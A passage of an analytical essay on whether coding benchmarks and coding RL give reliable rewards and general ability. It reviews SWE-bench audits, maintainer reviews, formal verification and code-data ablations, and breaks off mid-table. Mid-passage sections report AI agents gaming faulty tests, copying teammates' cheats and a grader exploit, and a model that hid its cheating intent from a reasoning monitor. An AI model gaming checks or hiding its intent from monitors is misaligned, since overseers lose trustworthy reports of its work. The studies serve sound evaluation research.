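The most thorough public checks have been of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests for the original fix pass and the older tests still do. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

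That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

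The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best models already solved 80.9% of it, so most of the remaining failures may have reflected faulty tasks rather than the models' ability. Many of the successes were doubtful too, because the tasks and their solutions are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

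OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark with longer tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken.

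Most of these faults cause false failures, which in training penalise good work and reward lucky guesses at what the original programmer wrote. False passes are harder to find. The engineers judged that the most common problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks was tests that check too little of the requested feature, while the agents judged this to be so in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, since people reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks the model had failed, so it was likely to find unfair tests but miss lenient ones.

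The private tasks a lab uses for training may be better or worse than benchmark tasks. But Poolside has millions of coding environments, and no lab could assign five engineers to check each one.

### What maintainers would merge

Even accurate tests check only what code does when it runs. The developers who maintain a project also care whether other people can understand the code and whether it will cause trouble later. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%,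 so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did. Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Only the second group are false passes in the strict sense, so the one-half figure can't be used directly in the calculation above.

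METR thinks the models could have done better. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The original human fixes were also small, averaging about 17 lines. In METR's earlier comparison, in 2025, the changes averaged over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

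METR's and OpenAI's results on false failures are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are more common among such tasks. An unfair test may also reject a change that is bad for other reasons. Neither result gives an error rate for tests in general.

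Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a repeatable test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that the company released in June. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed what a change would need before they would merge it, including good tests of its own, a sensible scope and a style that fits the project. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one. Such a change scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the remaining points. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%.

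Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on more projects and has 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the eight models in its results table with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These are average scores with partial credit, so 45.5% doesn't mean the model completed 45.5% of the tasks.

Cognition says that models have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints, and foreseeing the long-term consequences of a change. The prompts in its FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark are deliberately short. Cognition contrasts them with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions list the features to leave out and specify the required speedup. A typical FrontierCode 2.0 criterion checks for thoroughness. The prompt describes a bug in one part of the program, but a similar part has the same bug, and a good engineer would fix both.

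Cognition chose the criteria, and because it sells a coding agent, it benefits if customers think the usual tests miss what matters in practice. But the criteria came from people who run the projects, and METR, which has nothing to sell, found a similar gap.

FrontierCode also suggests that experts can turn much of what they know into criteria if they have enough time, which would partly solve the problem of the hospital appointment system's unwritten rules. At 40 hours a task, though, a million training tasks would take about 20,000 years of full-time work. Even code that maintainers have already merged is unreliable as a reference solution. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted, often because reviewers found cases that the change had missed.

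### Cheating among agents that share their work

Faulty tests do more harm when agents can see which work has passed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code was bound to fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. The faults were deliberate, but the dilemma resembles the one OpenAI's auditors found in SWE-bench, where a correct answer often fails.

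Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty record and no such sentence.

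When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

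The habit of cheating could also carry over to a second problem with a fresh record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But the effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

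Vaid's models were already trained and learned nothing permanent during the experiments, so the findings concern how agents use test results, not how rewards affect training. Fourteen of the experiments also relied on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test had accepted, so a bad test does not always lead to cheating. A lab that wants to train teams of agents on one another's accepted work still has good reason to worry, because a single wrongly accepted solution can become an example for the whole team.

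### Machine-checked proofs

The labs could reply that they can use formal verification instead of relying on ordinary tests. Someone states exactly what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms, step by step, that the program does it for every permitted input. For example, a proof can show that a leap-year function is correct for every year, while three tests would check only three years.

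Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), on work with the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 points at which existing test programs call the libraries. They guarantee that, in a mathematical model of the computer, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or a memory error.

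OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software converted existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs, into formal statements to prove. Nobody had to write those statements from scratch, so a lab could probably produce training rewards of this kind in bulk. The rewards would be very hard to fool on the property they cover, but that property is narrow, and a program that did nothing and exited normally would also have it.

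For anything broader, someone still has to specify what the program should do, and the specification can be weak or missing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification says only that the result must not be negative, a function that always returns 0 can be proved to meet it, even though 0 is the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

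Vempaty and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a set of simple tasks, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a separate specification. The 99.1% acceptance rate is therefore very weak evidence that the programs do their job. However, a specification isn't necessarily empty because this link is missing, and the earlier system was not meant to prove general correctness. The researchers' own system was stricter and required every proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% failed on another. Some of those tests may have been faulty.

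Hillel Wayne teaches and promotes TLA+, a language for checking the designs of complex systems, but is wary of the recent enthusiasm for it. In *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), he points out that TLA+ cannot even express some properties people might want to verify.

A proof that a program is correct also doesn't cover the other software that the program depends on. According to a post on kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in a language called Lean and proved it correct. Testing then found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs in order to run.

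The automatic grader can also be faulty. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment in which a swarm of AI agents working on mathematical proofs had honestly solved 37 problems when one agent found a flaw in the grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the agents used it to pass the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents checked the fake proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

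### Graders that read the code

Another reply is to run the tests and also have the work read by a learned verifier, a model trained to judge whether an attempt is correct. If a verifier rejected nine in ten of the wrong attempts that pass the tests in the first example, and accepted all the correct ones, the share of accepted attempts that were correct would rise from 71% to 96%.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this job. The reviewer that caught nearly every cheat in Vaid's experiment was an ordinary released model. Models can also find faults that tests rarely reveal, such as logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. These bugs seldom cause a failure that an automatic tool would detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest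 worked best.

A verifier that is accurate today may not stay accurate once another model trains against it, because training will find and reinforce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues with a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, heavy training produced a model that kept cheating but hid its intention from its written reasoning. A lab can slow this by replacing its verifiers often and having people check samples, though both add to the cost of a reward that was meant to be cheap.

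A rubric makes the grader's job more definite: people list the criteria for a task, and a model decides whether the work meets each one. FrontierCode combines rubrics with ordinary tests. Lu and colleagues put every task through several rounds of review and tried to fool the graders, because rubric grading is subjective. By their own measurement, FrontierCode has 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro. That is promising for the labs, which can use rubrics to reward the judgement and foresight that Warner and Kant hope a model will learn from software.

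But rubrics also work outside code. A doctor could write one for hospital discharge letters that requires the writer to list every medicine, explain any change of dose and tell the patient when to seek help. A model could check those points much as it checks whether a programmer fixed both copies of a bug. If rubrics are good enough to train a model on the parts of software engineering that tests miss, a lab could also use them to train a model directly on medicine or law. So rubrics may save the labs' training method but also weaken their case for starting with software.

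Code would still have some advantages. A grader can settle many of the points on its list by running the program, whereas it can't send a discharge letter to a thousand patients and see who is readmitted. Tests can also reject most bad attempts before a slower, more expensive grader sees them. Code is therefore probably still one of the cheapest subjects to train on, although it saves the least money on training the kind of judgement that a general intelligence would need most.

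## Experiments that add or remove code in training data

Rewards that are easy to compute are much less useful to a coding-first lab if a model trained on code learns only to code. Researchers usually check whether it learns more by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures what changes. They train models that are identical except for the share of code in their data, then test them on tasks that contain no code, such as logic puzzles, school science or questions about everyday objects.

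Most of these experiments concern pre-training, in which a model predicts code but never runs it, so they are only indirect evidence about RL on coding tasks. But they do test whether code helps form a model's general abilities, which studies of schoolchildren could not settle.

### What the code displaces

These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because adding code to a fixed amount of training data means removing other text. Suppose a team trains each model on 100 billion tokens. A model whose data is 25% code gets 75 billion tokens of ordinary text, while a model without code gets all 100 billion. If the first model is worse at history, the reason may be that it trained on less history, not that code did harm. If it is better at logic, the gain may come from the code or from removing text that was mostly advertising. The experiment compares code with the text it replaced, so the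 same code can look good in one study and bad in another.

The team could instead keep all the text and add code to it. The code then displaces no text, but the model with code also gets more training, and extra data of another kind might have helped as much.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) used both designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Their "competitive" design keeps the total amount of data fixed, and their "additive" design keeps the amount of text fixed. More code made models better at arithmetic. It also made them better at combining familiar parts in new ways when the output had a formal structure, as in turning an English sentence into a logical formula. But it could make them worse at purely linguistic tasks and at tasks that need factual knowledge.

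The additive design is better for testing whether code teaches a model anything besides coding. The competitive design is closer to the choice labs face, since they must decide how to spend a limited budget.

### The early case for code

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared two Chinese-language models with 2.6 billion parameters each. One was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the other on a similar 100 gigabytes plus 50 gigabytes of Python. The model trained on code did better on all four reasoning tests that didn't involve programming. Its accuracy was 36.1% against 32.2% on analogies from the civil service examination, 28.7% against 27.0% on questions from the national judicial examination, 46.1% against 45.9% on school science, and 40.9% against 36.4% on logic. But every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22,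 so that test probably had 22 questions, and the gain was probably one more right answer.

The model with code also beat a text-only model with 13 billion parameters on three of the four tests. But the larger text-only model, despite being five times the size of the smaller one, did no better on law and slightly worse on science, so those two tests are poor measures of reasoning at this level.

The code was added to the existing data, so the gains could also come from training on 50% more data. The two models also split text into tokens differently, with vocabularies of 40,000 and 130,044 tokens. Ma and colleagues conclude that code improves reasoning "almost without negative transfer on other tasks". But on a reading comprehension test, where a model has to pick the answer out of a passage, the score fell from 15.3 to 8.7 out of 100. They suggest that the model had learned neither kind of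 data thoroughly and confused the two.

They also tried adding code only during fine-tuning, when a finished model trains further on a smaller set of examples. The 2.6-billion-parameter text model improved on logic and law but got worse at science and analogies, so they recommend adding code during pre-training.

The most favourable evidence for the labs comes from Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), who trained models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters for *To Code, or Not To Code?*, first released in 2024. They found that including code improved natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2% compared with training on text alone. These are best-case, relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to 54.1. Another model, acting as a judge, also preferred the written answers of the models trained with code more often, by up to 6.6%.

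The best overall results came when code made up about a quarter of the data. When it made up more than three quarters, performance on knowledge tasks fell severely. This is a problem for labs that specialise in code, since the best mix for general ability was still about three-quarters text. However, high-quality synthetic code helped more than large amounts of code from the web. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, the synthetic code consisted of formally verified Python solutions to set problems. Coding-first labs are well placed to produce such data in bulk. The researchers could not afford to test very large models, but they expected their findings to hold at that scale.

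The gain in world knowledge is surprising, because source code contains few facts about the world and replaced text that contains many. What counted as code may explain the gain.

### Bare code and hard mathematics

Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup languages such as HTML and Markdown as code, so a page about the French Revolution written in Markdown would count, even though it is ordinary text with a few symbols for headings and links. A later paper, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), used a much narrower definition. It sorted 10 trillion tokens into seven categories. "Code" meant standalone programs, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub, without their comments and explanations. Material that mixes code with prose, such as a worked finance problem with a few lines of Python, went into a separate category.

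They then trained one model on everything and another without the standalone code, keeping the total number of tokens the same. They replaced the code with proportionally more of the other six kinds of data, including the mixed material. The model without code was much worse at programming but better at mathematics, where the model with code scored 14.38% lower on average. The loss was concentrated in the harder tests. The model with code scored 22.64% lower on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but 0.4% higher on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. These percentages are also relative, so a loss of 22.64% would turn a score of 50 into 38.7.

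The researchers repeated the comparison with four smaller models and say that the pattern is the same, but this is only partly true. All four scored 1.3 to 5 points lower in mathematics overall when trained with code. They also did worse on a set of 500 competition problems, of which the model with 5 billion parameters solved 38.0% with code and 45.4% without. However, all four did better with code on OlympiadBench, a harder test on which the main model did 47.16% worse with code. The results table also probably contains a copying error, because two models have identical totals in four of the five categories of ability. Their mathematics totals differ, so the error may not affect those. There is fairly good evidence that standalone code reduced these models' mathematical ability, but the size of the loss and the effect on the hardest problems are uncertain.

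Zhao, Fang and colleagues think that the gains in earlier studies came largely from text that reasons step by step, often using code or formulas, rather than from programs as such. To test a related idea, they trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to find passages in their mathematical data that were organised like code. In one example, the solution to a divisibility problem is a series of labelled steps, with each reduction on its own line. When they replaced part of the other mathematical data with such passages, without increasing the total, the average mathematics score rose by 17.56%. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K, and programming scores hardly changed.

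This shows that well-structured mathematics is good training for mathematics, but that isn't enough to support the researchers' explanation. Both models were trained with the mixture of code and prose, so the experiment didn't measure what the mixture contributed. The selected passages were also longer, averaging 2,821 characters or words (the unit is not clear) against 531 in the ordinary MATH collection, and they contained more steps. The fuller solutions might have helped regardless of their layout.

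A coding-first lab could accept all of this, because real software projects include comments and design discussions that explain the code. But if models learn from the explanations rather than the code itself, software is less special as a source of training data, because engineering reports, mathematical proofs and good legal judgments also explain their reasoning.

### Code and physical common sense

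Models trained with standalone code also scored slightly lower on two tests of everyday knowledge. PIQA tests knowledge of ordinary objects and actions, such as how best to separate an egg yolk from the white. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the sentence that plausibly continues a description of an everyday scene. In the main comparison by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, the model with code scored 2.11% lower on PIQA and 2.39% lower on HellaSwag. At 5 billion parameters, the difference on PIQA disappeared, and the HellaSwag score fell from 62.8 without code to 61.6 with it.

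Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, found a similar pattern at Google. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of data, then calculated the linear correlation, from −1 to 1, between the share of code and each test score. As the share of code rose, the larger models' scores tended to fall on PIQA (−0.77) and HellaSwag (the paper gives both −0.94 and −0.80). Their scores tended to rise on questions about social situations (+0.51) and on two tests of more general knowledge and reasoning (+0.24 and +0.35). Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world, so it may weaken physical reasoning while helping with more abstract logic.

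The evidence for the positive half of this finding is weak. With nine independent mixtures, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and all three positive correlations are well below that. The mixtures were also not fully independent, because they combined only three shares of code (25%, 35% and 45%) with three sources of web text.

The negative half of the result is stronger statistically, but its cause is unclear. As code rose from 25% to 45% of the training data, web text fell from 65% to 25%, and curated material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10% to 30%. Code and curated text always rose by the same amount, so no analysis of these mixtures can separate their effects. The models trained on the most code were also trained on less than half as much web text, which is where people describe everyday tasks such as cooking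 dinner and mending bicycles, and this may be why they knew less about such things.

The same explanation fits the results of Zhao, Fang and colleagues, whose model without code got more of every other kind of text. Together, the two studies make it fairly believable that replacing everyday writing with code causes a small loss of physical common sense, but they give no reason to think that code itself damages it. The loss may persist after further training. In Fan and colleagues' larger models, fine-tuning on general instructions barely changed how the mixtures ranked on HellaSwag. Whether images or data from robots could restore this knowledge is a separate question.

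### Which properties of code matter

If code does help with other tasks, it might be because programs are logically precise, because they are neatly laid out, or because their comments explain them. Separating these possibilities takes many experiments, and fine-tuning takes little enough compute to allow them. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) carried out 3,331 runs on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They built one set of 120,000 coding questions answered in ten programming languages and another of 120,000 questions answered in prose.

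One study compared four versions of each of 14 models, with one left without further training and the others fine-tuned on code, on prose, or on an equal mixture of the two. Either the code version or the mixed version did best on 64% of the natural-language tasks and on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and in understanding code. The 64% is little evidence that code helps with natural language, because two of the four versions counted as a win for code, so chance alone would give about 50%, and half the mixed version's training data was prose. The result for mathematics is more convincing, but the code and prose sets came from different questions, so the difference in subjects may have mattered as much as the difference between code and prose.

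The more informative part of the study compares code with altered versions of the same code. One of the original programs removes the vowels from a word and puts a dot before each remaining letter. Waheed and colleagues damaged the wording of the programs by giving variables meaningless names, swapping keywords for nonsense or foreign words, or adding absurd comments, such as a warning that the code might summon aliens. They changed the structure by deleting all the spaces and line breaks, translating the program into an invented language, or rewriting it as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), a flowchart or a numbered list of prose instructions.

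Changing structure did more harm on average than changing wording, especially in mathematics and coding. But on tasks other than writing programs, pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as real code or better, with far fewer tokens. Numbered prose instructions generally did worst, although they described the same steps in the same order. Code with nonsensical comments still did surprisingly well.

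In fine-tuning, a compact, regular notation for steps and choices therefore seems to matter more than the ability to run, since flowcharts and programs full of nonsense keywords also help and neither can run. A lab could write the rules for granting asylum or diagnosing anaemia as a flowchart and train a model on that. Code's advantage would then be that so much of it already exists.

The damaged code may have succeeded for another reason. All these models had already seen a great deal of code in pre-training, so fine-tuning may have taught them little and mainly prompted them to use abilities they already had. In that case, damaged code would work nearly as well as intact code. The experiments cannot show what a model that had never seen code would have learned from the same fine-tuning.

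The programming language made only a small difference. Python tended to work best for natural-language tasks, perhaps because it looks most like English. Java and Rust, which make the programmer spell out more detail, often worked best for mathematics.

### Leaving out one collection at a time

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much each of several data collections contributes to a small model. They trained one model on all the collections and others with one collection left out of each, then measured how well each model predicted separate samples of code, mathematics and general knowledge.

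Leaving out StarCoder, a large collection of source code, made the models worse at predicting code and mathematics but had little effect on general knowledge. StarCoder helped with mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped with code. This supports the labs' focus on code over the view that mathematics is the better foundation. However, in the experiment by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, mathematical data raised the main model's score on one competitive programming test by 37.11%, although their smaller models did not consistently benefit.

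However, leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational content, hurt performance the most in all three areas, including code. Even a model meant only for programming would apparently do badly without general text.

The way the team built its samples partly explains both results. They chose passages with the same classifier used to select pages for FineWeb-Edu, which gave that collection an advantage. The mathematical sample came partly from AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical source code, so StarCoder may have helped with the code in that sample and not with the mathematics. Predicting a passage well also doesn't show that a model can solve problems.

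In its fine-tuning experiments, the team used actual problems. It took a model with 950 million parameters that had learned to follow instructions, then trained copies of it on worked solutions in mathematics, science or programming. The programming copy solved 16.2% of the problems in MATH, against 57.4% for the mathematics copy, which had the advantage of training on the subject being tested. The science copy also did better than the programming copy, solving 23.8% of the problems in MATH and 62.2% of those in GSM8K, where the programming copy solved 31.0%. On MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, the science copy scored 45.6% and the programming copy 39.9%, even though the science collection had 802,000 examples and the programming collection had 2.2 million.

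This is close to a direct test of transfer, and code did worse than science. Format may explain part of the difference, since a model trained only on programming may answer a word problem with a program. Science is also closer to mathematics than code is, in that its solutions explain calculations in words. Adding code to the science examples still raised the MATH score from 23.8% to 29.4%. But adding it to the mathematics examples lowered the MMLU score from 43.1% to 40.4%, which suggests that the model was too small to learn both kinds of material well.

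### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Aryabumi and colleagues found that the best share of code was about 25%, which is the lowest share that Fan and colleagues tried. If scores rise up to that point and then fall, the first team measured both the rise and the fall, while the second measured only the fall. Results also depend on what counts as code, because markup and annotated examples contain facts and explanations that bare programs lack, and on the rest of the training data. A model that already gets plenty of good mathematics learns less about careful reasoning from code, and is hurt more if code replaces that mathematics.

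Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Training on code seems to help most on tasks whose answers have a formal structure, such as arithmetic or logical formulas, and to help least, or do harm, on tasks that depend on having read about the subject. Researchers call both kinds of task "reasoning", so they can truthfully report that code improves reasoning or that it doesn't.

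These experiments don't establish what code does for a large model. Poolside's Laguna M.1 has 28 times as many parameters as the largest model that Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned. Small models also do so badly on hard tests that differences between them can be meaningless. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the smaller models that Zhao, Fang and colleagues tested solved fewer than one problem on average, whether or not their training data included code.

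The effect of a change in training data can reverse as models get larger. Fan and colleagues found that switching from less selective web text to FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on one group of language tests by 5 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. On one test in that group, the correlation between accuracy and the share of code in the training data went from slightly positive at the smaller size to −0.68 at the larger.

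Adding code to the training data may do less harm in larger models, which have more room for different skills. In the experiment by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, adding code lowered scores on school science by 10.6 points at 1 billion parameters but by only 3.3 points at 5 billion. The loss in mathematics shrank from 5 points to 1.4. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a defender of the coding-first plan could reasonably hope that the loss disappears at the size of a commercial model. The largest labs may also run short of good text. Code would then replace a second or third pass over the same text, and the loss would be smaller still.

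Most of these models were also trained on code only in short passages. Ma and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, and Fan and colleagues used passages of 4,096, which is a few hundred lines of code. Zhao, Fang and colleagues discarded Python files of more than 10,000 tokens. A model trained only on fragments cannot learn much about the large systems that Warner and Kant base their argument on.

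The amount and kind of text that code displaced varied as much as the results did:

| Study | Stage and size (parameters) | What code replaced | Gains with code | Losses with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Pre-training, 2.6 billion | Nothing; they added it to a similar amount of text | Analogies +3.9 points, law +1.7, science +0.1 | Reading comprehension −6.6 points |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Pre-training, 470 million to 2.8 billion | Text | Up to 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in knowledge (relative) | Knowledge, when code exceeded three quarters of the data |
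| Petty and colleagues | Pre-training | Text in one design, nothing in the other | Arithmetic; tasks with formally structured output | Some linguistic and factual tasks |
| Zhao, Fang and colleagues | Pre-training, 1 billion, 5 billion and others | All other kinds of data, in proportion | Programming | Mathematics −14.4%, PIQA −2.1%, HellaSwag −2.4% (relative, main model) |
| Fan and colleagues | Pre-training, 240 million and 1 billion | Web text, while curated text also rose | Social and abstract questions, within the range of chance | Physical common sense |
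| Waheed and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 0.6 to 8 billion | Prose answers to different questions | Mathematics and coding | No consistent loss |
| Zhao, Chang and colleagues | Pre-training, under 1 billion | Other collections | Prediction of code and mathematics | None clear; little effect on general knowledge |
| Zhao, Chang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 950 million | Worked solutions in science | Programming | GSM8K −31.2 points, MATH −7.6, MMLU −5.7 |

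## Experiments that train on coding by trial and error and test elsewhere

The coding-first labs' plans depend on RL, which comes after pre-training. Since 2024, researchers have used RL to train models on coding tasks and then tested them on unfamiliar software projects, mathematics, and questions about law and medicine. One group has instead trained a model on office work and tested it on software.

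### One round of training

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. All three work for Surge AI, which built the tasks they used. A typical task consists of a real software project, frozen at one point in its history, and a written request for a change. The model attempts each task eight separate times in a sealed-off environment.

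When an attempt ends, the program runs hidden tests for each requirement in the request, along with tests of the project's existing features. The reward is the fraction of the requirement tests that the attempt passes, or zero if it breaks any test of an existing feature.

Suppose a request comes with 12 checks, and the model makes four attempts rather than eight. Attempt A passes all 12 checks and earns 1, B passes 9 and earns 0.75, and C passes 3 and earns 0.25. Attempt D passes all 12 but breaks an old feature, so it earns 0. As in the leap-year example, the program subtracts the group's average (0.5) from each reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation (about 0.395), which measures how spread out the rewards are. The resulting scores, or advantages, are +1.265 for A, +0.632 for B, −0.632 for C and −1.265 for D.

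The program then adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here x is the task, yᵢ is attempt i, Aᵢ is its advantage and G is the number of attempts. The ratio ρᵢ is the adjusted model's probability of producing attempt i divided by the old model's, and it starts at 1. J increases when A or B becomes more likely, or when C or D becomes less likely.

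The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Because the formula takes the smaller of its two terms, clipping can limit the credit for an improvement but can't reduce the penalty for a change for the worse. With ε = 0.2, attempt A contributes 1.265 to the sum at first and can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.265, or about 1.52. Once A is 20% more likely than before, making it even more likely adds nothing to the sum in that round, so a few lucky attempts can't change the model drastically.

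Most of the experiments use some version of this method, which is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An agent's attempt can run to many thousands of tokens, so Mehta and colleagues use a variant that averages the ratio over the attempt's length. Other teams add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If attempts could only pass or fail, and the model solved a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts would fail in about 66% of groups. Partial credit avoids much of this waste, but someone has to break each request into separate checks.

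### Learning to use error messages

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models to make better use of feedback from running their code while solving programming contest problems. After the model writes a solution, a program runs it on a few public tests and sends back any errors or wrong outputs. The model can then revise its solution, with three tries in all. The reward is 1 if the final solution passes every test, including private ones, and −1 if it doesn't, with a penalty of 0.2 for replies that contain no valid code. Because some tests are private, the model cannot earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

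RLEF trains a second model to predict the reward and scores each attempt by how far its reward exceeds that prediction, instead of comparing attempts within a group. Poolside applies the same principle to whole software projects.

After the training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 40.1% of contest problems within three tries, up from 27.5%. To test whether the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with the output of a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer of their mistakes.

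Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 10.5% to 16.0% when it could see its errors, but lowered it from 11.8% to 9.7% when it had three independent tries without feedback. The model had apparently learned to correct itself rather than to program better from scratch. That skill could be useful in other work too, provided the model gets feedback on what went wrong.

The gains shrank when the models had many more tries. With 100 responses and ten final submissions per problem, RL raised the larger model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. The model could evidently produce many of the right solutions before RL, which mainly helped it find them in fewer tries. If that is true of coding RL in general, any transfer to other subjects will depend heavily on what the model learned in pre-training.

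### Unfamiliar software projects

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 requests for changes to software projects and 700 tasks at the command line. After a single pass through them, the model did better on all six of the coding benchmarks they tried:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% confidence interval for the gain, in points |
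|---|---|---|---|---|
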